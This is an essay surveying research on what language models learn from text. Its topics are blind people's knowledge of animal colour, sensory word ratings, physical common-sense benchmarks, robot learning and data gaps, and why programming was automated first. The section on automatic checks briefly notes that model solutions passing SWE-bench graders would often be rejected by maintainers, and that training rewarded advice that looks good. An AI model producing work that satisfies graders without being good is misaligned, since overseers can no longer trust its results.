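People born blind also learn about sight largely through language. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by the animals' shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results. They also scored how consistently sighted people described their piles, with a higher score when people used the same few words.

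| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest of the three to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

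The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought the same of elephants. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears as larger than cows. Inference was occasionally more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly answered that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants answered that they have skin.

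However, people may not mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours applied to the same 30 animals. Only 25% of the mentions gave the animal's typical colour, and for 23 of the animals the most frequent colour was an untypical one, as in "white elephant". Blind people could therefore have been learning from descriptions, but bad ones. Ostarek and colleagues add that people also have to learn what kind of animal a crow is, probably from language, so learning from descriptions is hard to separate from inferring from kinds. This seems right, and it makes colour a good example of reporting bias causing ignorance in people.

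The high agreement about shape is limited evidence of what language models can learn from text. Blind people have felt round, long and pointed things, so a description of a shape can remind them of objects they have touched. The philosopher John Locke made this point in the 17th century, and Kim and colleagues could not rule it out as an explanation of their results. A model trained only on text has no sense of touch. Colour is a fairer comparison, since neither the model nor a person blind from birth has experienced it.

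Blind people do learn a good deal about how colours relate to one another. Many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts. Many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, as Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language*. They even judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do, as Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*

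Van Paridon and Lupyan argue in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* that people can learn the meanings of words such as "red" from the words that appear near them. "Red" and "orange" both appear near fire, sunsets and autumn leaves, while "green" appears near grass. A learner who tracks these patterns will place red nearer to orange than to green without having seen the colours. Language models learn from the same kind of pattern, and Hauptman and colleagues cite several experiments in which models trained only on text reconstructed the similarities between colours.

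Hauptman and colleagues also asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Sighted individuals' answers correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind individuals' answers at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated on average at 0.50 with those of blind and sighted individuals.

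Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, saying for example that colours in a fairy-tale book catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen". GPT-4's answers about the difference within each pair correlated at 0.60 with blind people's answers and 0.23 with sighted people's. With 30 pairs, this gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if GPT-4 and the blind participants had both learned about colour from language.

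### Rating words for smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models with people. It used two existing collections of ratings, in which 829 and about 3,500 people had judged words on a total of 18 scales, covering general qualities such as pleasantness, six senses, and movements of five parts of the body. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro rate the 4,442 words common to both collections. Because the models at first responded that they had no body, the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

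For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person would. They also compared how far apart models and people placed the words across all the scales. If a rater gives words i and j the scores rᵢₖ and rⱼₖ on scale k, the distance between the words is √Σₖ(rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ)². Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses, even though people experience all three partly by smell. The researchers correlated a model's distances with a person's to measure how similarly the two arrange the words.

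| Kind of feature | Example | Cases where a model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another | GPT-4's average correlation of distances | GPT-3.5's average correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities | How exciting is a flower? | 16 of 28 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Senses | How much do people experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Movement | How much do people experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

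The number of close matches falls steadily from general qualities to senses to movement. When measured by distance, however, the two GPT models did almost as well on the senses as on general qualities, and much worse only on movement. The two Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement than on general qualities, with no clear difference between the senses and movement. Results also varied a lot between individual scales. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms, but only 0.64 for excitement, which is a general quality.

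To test whether training on images helps, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had trained only on text. The models trained on images agreed more closely with people, mainly on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. Agreement about concreteness, which is closely related to vision, rose from 0.71 in GPT-3.5 to 0.93 in GPT-4, while agreement about excitement stayed at 0.64. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, but a general improvement would probably have raised both. Agreement about touch also improved, although nobody had trained the models on touch.

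Images may help without being necessary. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text model, did about as well as GPT-4. The role of images also complicates Hauptman and colleagues' comparison with blind people, because they describe their GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because understanding a movement depends more on having made it. A later experiment suggests that models contain more information about movement than their ratings indicate. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 others.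 Its similarity to people, measured in much the same way as before, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet similarity on movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

The few thousand ratings used to train the model contain no sensations, so it must have built on what it had already learned. Some of the improvement may just have come from learning how people use the rating scale. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings improved very little.

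Ratings of this kind are also a limited test of sensory knowledge. They record that people experience a rose largely by smell, but not what a rose smells like, or whether it smells more like a lily or a peony. The research on colour comes closer to testing knowledge of how experiences within one sense relate to each other.

### Knowing something without bringing it up

A model may answer direct questions about the senses well but not use that knowledge when it isn't asked about them. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, feelings, social life, and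 word associations) and measured whether models and people used each category for the same words.

The best model's answers had an average correlation of only 0.38 with people's, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many word associations and too few feelings, and larger models did not reliably do better. But when the researchers asked models to rate words directly on 14 scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. In two smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family, the researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked categories such as the senses. Strengthening such a pattern made the model list more properties of that kind.

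*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarises an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, a model asked why a loaf of bread is heavy might list causes without mentioning how the dough should have felt, though it could describe the feel if asked.

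### Physical common sense around the world

Tests of physical common sense cover what people do with objects and what happens as a result. A typical question gives a goal, such as keeping dough moist while it rises, and a choice of methods. The broadest recent test is *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote for 141 languages and dialects. One part has 103 questions translated from English, each with four possible answers. The other has 100 questions per language, mostly written from scratch by speakers of the language, with two possible answers each. About 60% of these involve local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture.

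The 2026 version covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and some of these models average over 90% on both parts. The best model with publicly available weights, Gemma 4 31B, averages 82.4% on the translated questions and 84.9% on the local ones. On the translated questions, it scores 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. Even the best models do badly in a few languages.

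| Language | Best score on translated questions (guessing gives 25%) | Best score on local questions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 37% | 75% |
| Lingala (Central Africa) | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95% | 76% |

The low scores on translated questions in Ekpeye and Idoma are mostly a language problem, since leading models can answer the same questions in English. In Lingala and Malagasy, models understand the language well but know less about everyday life where people speak it. This difference in knowledge is larger than the difference in scores, because some correct answers are guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). For Lingala, k is 89% on the translated questions and 44% on the local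 ones. However, the local questions may be harder, and 100 questions are not many.

Some contributors who wrote local questions also tried having models draft them. Two groups that reported figures kept only 15% and 22% of the drafts, and a Tamil group found the drafts "consistently inadequate". Choosing the right answer seems to be easier for models than writing a good question about local life.

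For widely written languages, these scores are strong evidence that models have learned ordinary physical facts despite reporting bias. But in these tests, as in written tests of laboratory work, someone has already noticed what matters and described it. A model can choose a damp cloth over a dry one to cover dough without being able to tell when real dough is drying out.

### Acting on a sensation

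Models have learned many facts about sensations, and a fair amount about how sensations compare, especially for colour. None of these experiments tests whether a model can act on a sensation, and answering questions well in words is poor evidence that it can. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a person blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. She may know the whole colour circle and which colours go together, but she can't tell which colour this shirt is, because she can't connect the shirt to the word.

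A camera can supply that connection for colour, and models trained on images can already name the colour of a shirt in a photograph. For the firmness of dough, a machine would need a pressure sensor and a way to learn which readings mean the dough is ready. More ratings of the word "knead" would not help. A machine can also act on a sensation without storing any facts about it, as an oven's thermostat does with heat.

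Facts may still be very useful to a learner that has the right sense. The sheet that compared a male chick's bead to a ball worked because the novices could see the bead and had seen balls. A model that has read a thousand descriptions of good dough can't feel dough, but those descriptions might shorten its training once it controls a robot with sensors in its fingers.

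## Can video and robot data supply the missing motor skill?

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to make these skills fast and effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are still not very good at it, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them.

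The skills that evolution made effortless are also poorly documented, because writers leave out what every reader can already do. Few people could explain how they pick up a cup, since they adjust their grip without noticing. Text therefore gives a model plenty of help with learning chess but almost none with learning to pick up a cup.

Engineers have struggled to program dexterity into robots themselves. According to Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, and handling objects has been hard for every roboticist since. The most common robot hand still has two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

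### The 100,000-year data gap

With enough examples, machine learning can teach a robot a skill without written instructions. The Robot Report notes that Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia believe this approach will make humanoid robots capable of surgery, factory work or housework within a few years. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but expects it to take much longer, because most of the data does not exist yet.

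Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, measures training data by how long a person would need to get through it. He estimates about 100,000 years for the text and images used to train a large model. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of training text give a similar figure. They amount to about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, nearly 90,000 years. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, and a large group of people and robots had spent most of a year collecting it. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's training data would take about 100,000 years.

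Goldberg's assumption that data is collected at a fixed rate is the easiest one to drop. Ten thousand robots recording for eight hours a day would produce about 3,300 years of data annually and close the gap in 30 years. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled that amount each year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year.

It is less clear whether an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of reading. A person can read about 14,000 words in that time, on almost any subject, while a robot may fold the same towel repeatedly. But the towel data record what happens when a gripper pulls on cloth, which the text may not cover at all.

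The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so he thinks robotics mainly lacks a learning algorithm as good as a person's. Without one, he says, companies have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

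A robot also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. It can start with a model that has already learned from the web.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements. Google's researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes their earlier system, SayCan, which used a language model only as a planner. SayCan could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to make the robot pick up the rag. Moving turned out to be harder than planning, and SayCan's instructions were only useful if the robot could already carry out each step.

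Training a VLA takes two stages, and the model then controls the robot in a loop.

1. Developers pretrain a model on text and images from the web. It learns to recognise a rag in a photograph, to connect it with the word "rag", and to predict that a placemat would be a poor substitute. It learns nothing about the particular arm it will control.

2. They train the model further on demonstrations. An operator moves the robot by remote control, often by moving a second arm that the first one copies, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. RT-2's developers used 130,000 demonstrations. For each moment in a recording, the model receives the image and the instruction, and the training program adjusts it to make the operator's next movement more probable. This stage connects what the camera shows to what the arm should do.

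3. When the robot is working, the model outputs a short string of numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. Conventional control software turns these into motor movements. The camera then takes another picture, and the model produces the next set of numbers.

A language model can learn to produce the numbers because they can be tokens like any others. For example, if a designer divides a one-metre range into 256 steps, each step gets its own token and covers about 4 millimetres.

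Pretraining on web data greatly reduces the amount of robot data needed. Without it, the demonstrations would have to include every object the robot might meet, under every name a person might use. A pretrained model may need only a few thousand demonstrations of picking things up for the robot to pick up a toy that appears in none of them, because the model has already learned what the toy looks like. But it can't learn from web data how far a particular gripper has to close before a towel stops slipping.

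Speed was a problem from the start. RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot, and produced one to three commands a second. A dropped glass falls about half a metre in a third of a second, so a robot that slow can't react in time to a slip that a person would correct without thinking.

### Where more data could come from

Each source of data leaves out something different.

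| Source | What it captures | What is missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of robots | Images and the exact position of every joint | Most of what the operator would normally feel |
| Cameras worn by workers | Hands and objects, from several angles | Forces, and commands for a robot's motors |
| Online video | A huge variety of tasks | Precise finger movements in three dimensions, and forces |
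| Simulation | Images, movements and forces, in any quantity | Realistic friction and small changes of shape |
| Robots in commercial use | Images, commands and results from real work | Anything outside the robot's job |

Remote control produces the most directly useful demonstrations, but slowly. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who describes people recording a 10 to 30 second activity hundreds of times to teach a robot one task. Holson guesses from videos that the resulting robots are precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle. Operators also have trouble doing more with a robot's fingers than opening and closing the whole hand, so the demonstrations contain little finger skill for a model to learn.

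Recording people directly avoids having to collect data through a slow robot. In 2025 Tesla gave workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras and filmed them folding T-shirts and picking things up. The robot company Figure announced that it would train its humanoids on first-person video of everyday life. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person and sees from about the same height, so the video needs less adapting for it than for a robot arm bolted to a table.

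YouTube is much larger, at about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, and a lot of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. That would cover about a third of the data gap he estimates, but only if software could recover the movements from the video. Software can track a hand in two-dimensional video only approximately, and Goldberg considers the result too noisy to train a robot. He does not expect anyone to solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

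Simulation has the opposite problem, because the program records every movement exactly but gets some of the physics wrong. It works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It works less well for handling objects, which depends on friction between microscopically uneven surfaces and on how materials give slightly under pressure. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

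Goldberg prefers to put robots to work early, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and to collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells package-sorting machines, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, but he also has results. Over four years, Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about 520 packages an hour per machine. Each machine drops a package a few times an hour, a failure rate below 1%.

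Twenty-two years of data and a lot of engineering produced better than 99% reliability at one narrow job, sorting packages. The data then helped Ambi move on to stacking packages, which is quite a different task. But warehouse data covers only what happens in warehouses, so it would not teach a robot to knead dough.

### The touch objection

Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, argued in 2025 that more video won't make robots dexterous, because dexterity depends on touch and force, which video doesn't record. A film of the Osaka baker, for example, could have shown his twist but not how hard he pressed.

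His evidence starts with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. The skin on the gripping side of a human hand has about 17,000 light-touch sensors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

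Brooks also argues that learning from raw data succeeded in speech and images with the help of decades of earlier engineering work on how to record sound and pictures so that a distant person could understand them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had found out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch. There is no standard way to record a touch, transmit it or play it back, so it is not clear what a large collection of touch data should contain.

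The films don't fully support his conclusion, because the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips. She could still sense forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers, so her situation differed from that of a robot learning from video. But her difficulty suggests that fingertip touch makes the task faster and more reliable, not that the task requires it.

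Remote control is a stronger counterexample. The operators Patel has in mind feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, yet they do useful work with it. Sight and rough control of the gripper must therefore be enough for that work, and a good enough model could learn it from the same signals. This argument doesn't extend to tasks the operators can't do.

Results from robots are mixed. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A person feels the thread catch when screwing in a bulb, and has much less need to feel it when unscrewing one. Brooks would predict this gap, although lining up a bulb with a socket also takes more precise vision. The same robot tied a rubbish bag in 44%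 of attempts and managed a ziplock bag in 40%.

However, robots have recently improved at tasks that involve a lot of contact. In tests by the robotics company XDOF, OpenAI's general language model GPT-6.2 Astra used a real two-armed robot to tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No AI had completed either task in that test before. These successes weaken the claim that progress must wait for a science of touch, but they don't show that robots can do these tasks as fast or as reliably as a person with working fingertips.

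Researchers have also begun to record some of what video misses. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to the wearer's own and about 10 centimetres away. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's. The robot hand has touch sensors in its fingers and palm, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The recordings therefore pair the wearer's finger movements with the robot's touch readings. They still leave out the forces in the wearer's arm, and the wearer doesn't feel the robot's touch on their skin. Brooks calls the device a step beyond video but a long way from capturing everything that people do with touch.

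### A robot on a production line

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. In the model's best-known result, a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid packed car parts with a 96% success rate (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*).

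The robot worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts, in the order the line needed them, and put each one in the right container. One model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the Chinese news report that gives these details, adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took or how many trials there were.

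A measured success rate is more precise when it comes from more trials. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%, while 480 out of 500 would narrow that range to between 94% and 97%. Even at 96%, the robot fails once in every 25 attempts. At the pace of Ambi's sorting machines, that would be about 20 failures an hour instead of a few.

The pilot is more impressive as evidence of how fast a robot can learn a new job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after only a few weeks of extra training and dropped very little when the robot moved to the real line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. Ambi's machines took years to collect their data. But metal brackets are rigid and hard to damage, so handling them requires less of the touch that Brooks is concerned about than handling a bag or a match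 does.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30 to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task, so a task that the older model completed 40% of the time would rise to between 52 and 80%. Some tasks improved far more. Closing the lid of a toolbox went from 0 to 93%, taking down a hanging mug from 29 to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The new model still failed the sweeping task about half the time.

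### Language models at the controls

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a specialised robot model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) described a test of general language models, sold mainly for writing, programming and office work. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, each in a different scene. It could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms, where the lighting, the layout and details such as the melody or shelf height had changed.

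| Model | Attempts completed, out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal on every attempt without disturbing a package. But in the models' 90 combined attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

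These results suggest that a machine can get motor skill without demonstrations on the body it will use. Astra had no human operator to copy in this test, and it carried only its own files from practice to the scored attempts. It appears to have combined general knowledge of space and objects with a few tries.

The models seem to succeed by calculating what people learn by feel. Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and move in predictable ways. Once a model has located them in an image, moving a finger to the right place is largely a matter of geometry, and these models are very good at writing programs that do geometry. Collins thought that a fast enough robot could ride a bicycle in a similar way, by following Polanyi's formula. Laundry has no fixed shape, so there is much less for the models to calculate.

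The test doesn't prove that ordinary text and images contained the skill. OpenAI employs roboticists, and Astra's training may have included robot data or practice in simulated worlds. Artificial Analysis's robot was simulated, which matters most for tasks that depend on friction and soft materials.

XDOF's tests used real robots and produced lower scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged a 41.2% success rate on 16 tasks with 30 attempts each, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. A general model can therefore handle at least some tasks with soft materials, even though Astra failed with the simulated laundry.

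Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. On five that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Two general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. The timing suggests that better general models account for much of the recent improvement. If robot skill depended mainly on hours of robot data, progress should have been steadier and the companies with the most robots should be in the lead. However, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and three months is a short period for projecting a trend.

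Words may also be a poor way for such a model to control a robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When the model controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a fairly hard test of picking out the right object, compared with 30% for conventional software. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. The list may simply have lacked the right movements, as written instructions often do.

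General models are still too slow and expensive for most physical work. Astra's predecessor paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and each attempt in Toropov's test cost about $5. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. Williams expects roboticists to use such models meanwhile to create simulations and training data. A slow model that can tie a knot even some of the time could record its successful attempts as demonstrations for a faster model, without a human operator. Goldberg's estimate did not account for such data.

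## Why did models master programming before most other office work?

Programming, closing a company's books and planning a marketing campaign all happen mostly on a screen, so the lack of a body can't explain why language models became good at programming much sooner than at the other two. Scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of AI and employment in the United States. In law, by contrast, models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam long before they could practise law.

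### Work that leaves a record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, attributes the difference to the records each kind of work leaves. For most jobs, the corpus contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work. A programmer's work is itself text, and much of it is public in repositories on sites such as GitHub, which store a project's code and the history of changes to it. A model that learns to predict the next token in a repository is therefore learning to write programs, whereas training on a guide to closing the books only teaches it to write guides. Such a guide may explain that the bank account should be reconciled first, but it doesn't show an accountant working through a ledger, finding that an invoice is missing and correcting the error.

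Reed asks how well models would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching the same level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is five million years of full-time work. He thinks most tasks are in this position now, writing that "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second main round of investment). He also thinks that learning more efficiently from data won't help where there is no data.

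Reed's example is Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says Claude, Anthropic's model, writes compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He has a similar problem with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks reading strategy threads and planning every round, and his plans are useless within about five minutes. But part of his trouble is that he can't predict his opponents, and a complete record of other people's games might not solve that.

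Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI training company Mechanize, took a similar view in Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. They think software is unusual because much of its tacit knowledge is online, while many other skills lack good training data. Erdil gave the example of Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. He thought Claude could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but it was stuck there for 48 hours when it played.

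Reed compares training a model on writing about work to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. The comparison weakens his argument in one respect, because AlphaZero didn't need any human games. It learned by playing against itself, using the rules of chess to determine who had won. For chess, at least, a reliable way to score attempts fully replaced a record of other people's work.

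### Work that a computer can check

A rival explanation for programming's lead is that attempts can be scored reliably. For example, a test can give a calendar program the date 28 February 2028 and check that it returns 29 February as the next day. A computer can run thousands of such tests in seconds, which makes programming well suited to reinforcement learning.

*Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) contrasts pretraining with reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a model to complete "2 + 2 =" with "4" because many people have written that, while reinforcement learning rewards "4" because it is correct. Tasks with right and wrong answers are much rarer than text and cost more to produce. According to Reed's summary of Mechanize's own account, one engineer spends about a week building a practice task to fix a single failure in a leading model.

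AI companies have spent much of this effort on programming because they hope to automate their own research and their staff can use a better programming model immediately. They probably also saw quicker returns from programming because it had public code and automatic tests. If so, the investment was partly a result of those two advantages, which makes it hard to say how much the investment itself added.

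Automatic tests also check only part of what makes a program good. A program can pass every test and still be hard for the next programmer to understand. SWE-bench tests models on fixing real software problems, and Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted.

### Fields that separate the two explanations

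Programming has both a public record and an automatic check, so it can't show which mattered more. Other fields have only one, or neither.

| Field | Is the work itself in the corpus? | Can a computer check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes, often with earlier versions | Mostly, by running tests |
| Mathematics | Proofs, but rarely the search for them | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language |
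| Fiction | Yes, but rarely the drafts | No |
| A newly released video game | No | Often, from the score |
| Closing a company's books | Rarely | Partly |
| Negotiation | Rarely | No |

Models have become very good at finding mathematical proofs, including for problems that had been open for decades. Mathematicians publish their proofs but not the approaches they abandoned or the hunch that made one step look promising. If models needed a record of the whole process, they should struggle to find proofs, even if they could write them up well, so their success favours the checking explanation.

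But checking was not enough by itself. Erdil points out that researchers tried methods like AlphaZero's on mathematics and did not get a competent mathematician. The later successes came from models that had first learned from a huge amount of text. A rough calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the model will have about ten successes to learn from. If the chance is one in a billion, it will almost certainly have none. Training on published proofs can raise the chance enough for some attempts to succeed, and the checker can then pick those out.

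Fiction is the opposite case. The text of a novel is the whole work, and the corpus contains many novels, but no computer can tell whether a novel is good. If a record of the work were enough, models should write novels about as well as they program. They write fluent prose, but it is hard to argue that they have matched good novelists as clearly as they have matched good programmers. This may be partly because mastery is harder to recognise without an agreed score.

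Besiroglu suggested testing whether a model could finish a video game released after its training, with no tutorials to read, so that it would have almost no record to draw on. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the simulated robot is similar evidence, but weaker than passing that test would be.

Most office work helps less in choosing between the explanations because it lacks both advantages. Accountants can compare total debits with total credits, which will reveal a mistyped amount but not a repair wrongly recorded as new equipment. Their ledgers are also private. Both explanations therefore predict that models will take longer to master accounting than programming.

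The most plausible explanation is that public code made models good enough to succeed some of the time, and developers could then use automatic tests to train them until they succeeded most of the time.

### What programmers do not write down

Even a repository leaves out some of what its programmers know. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers of large public projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

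The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

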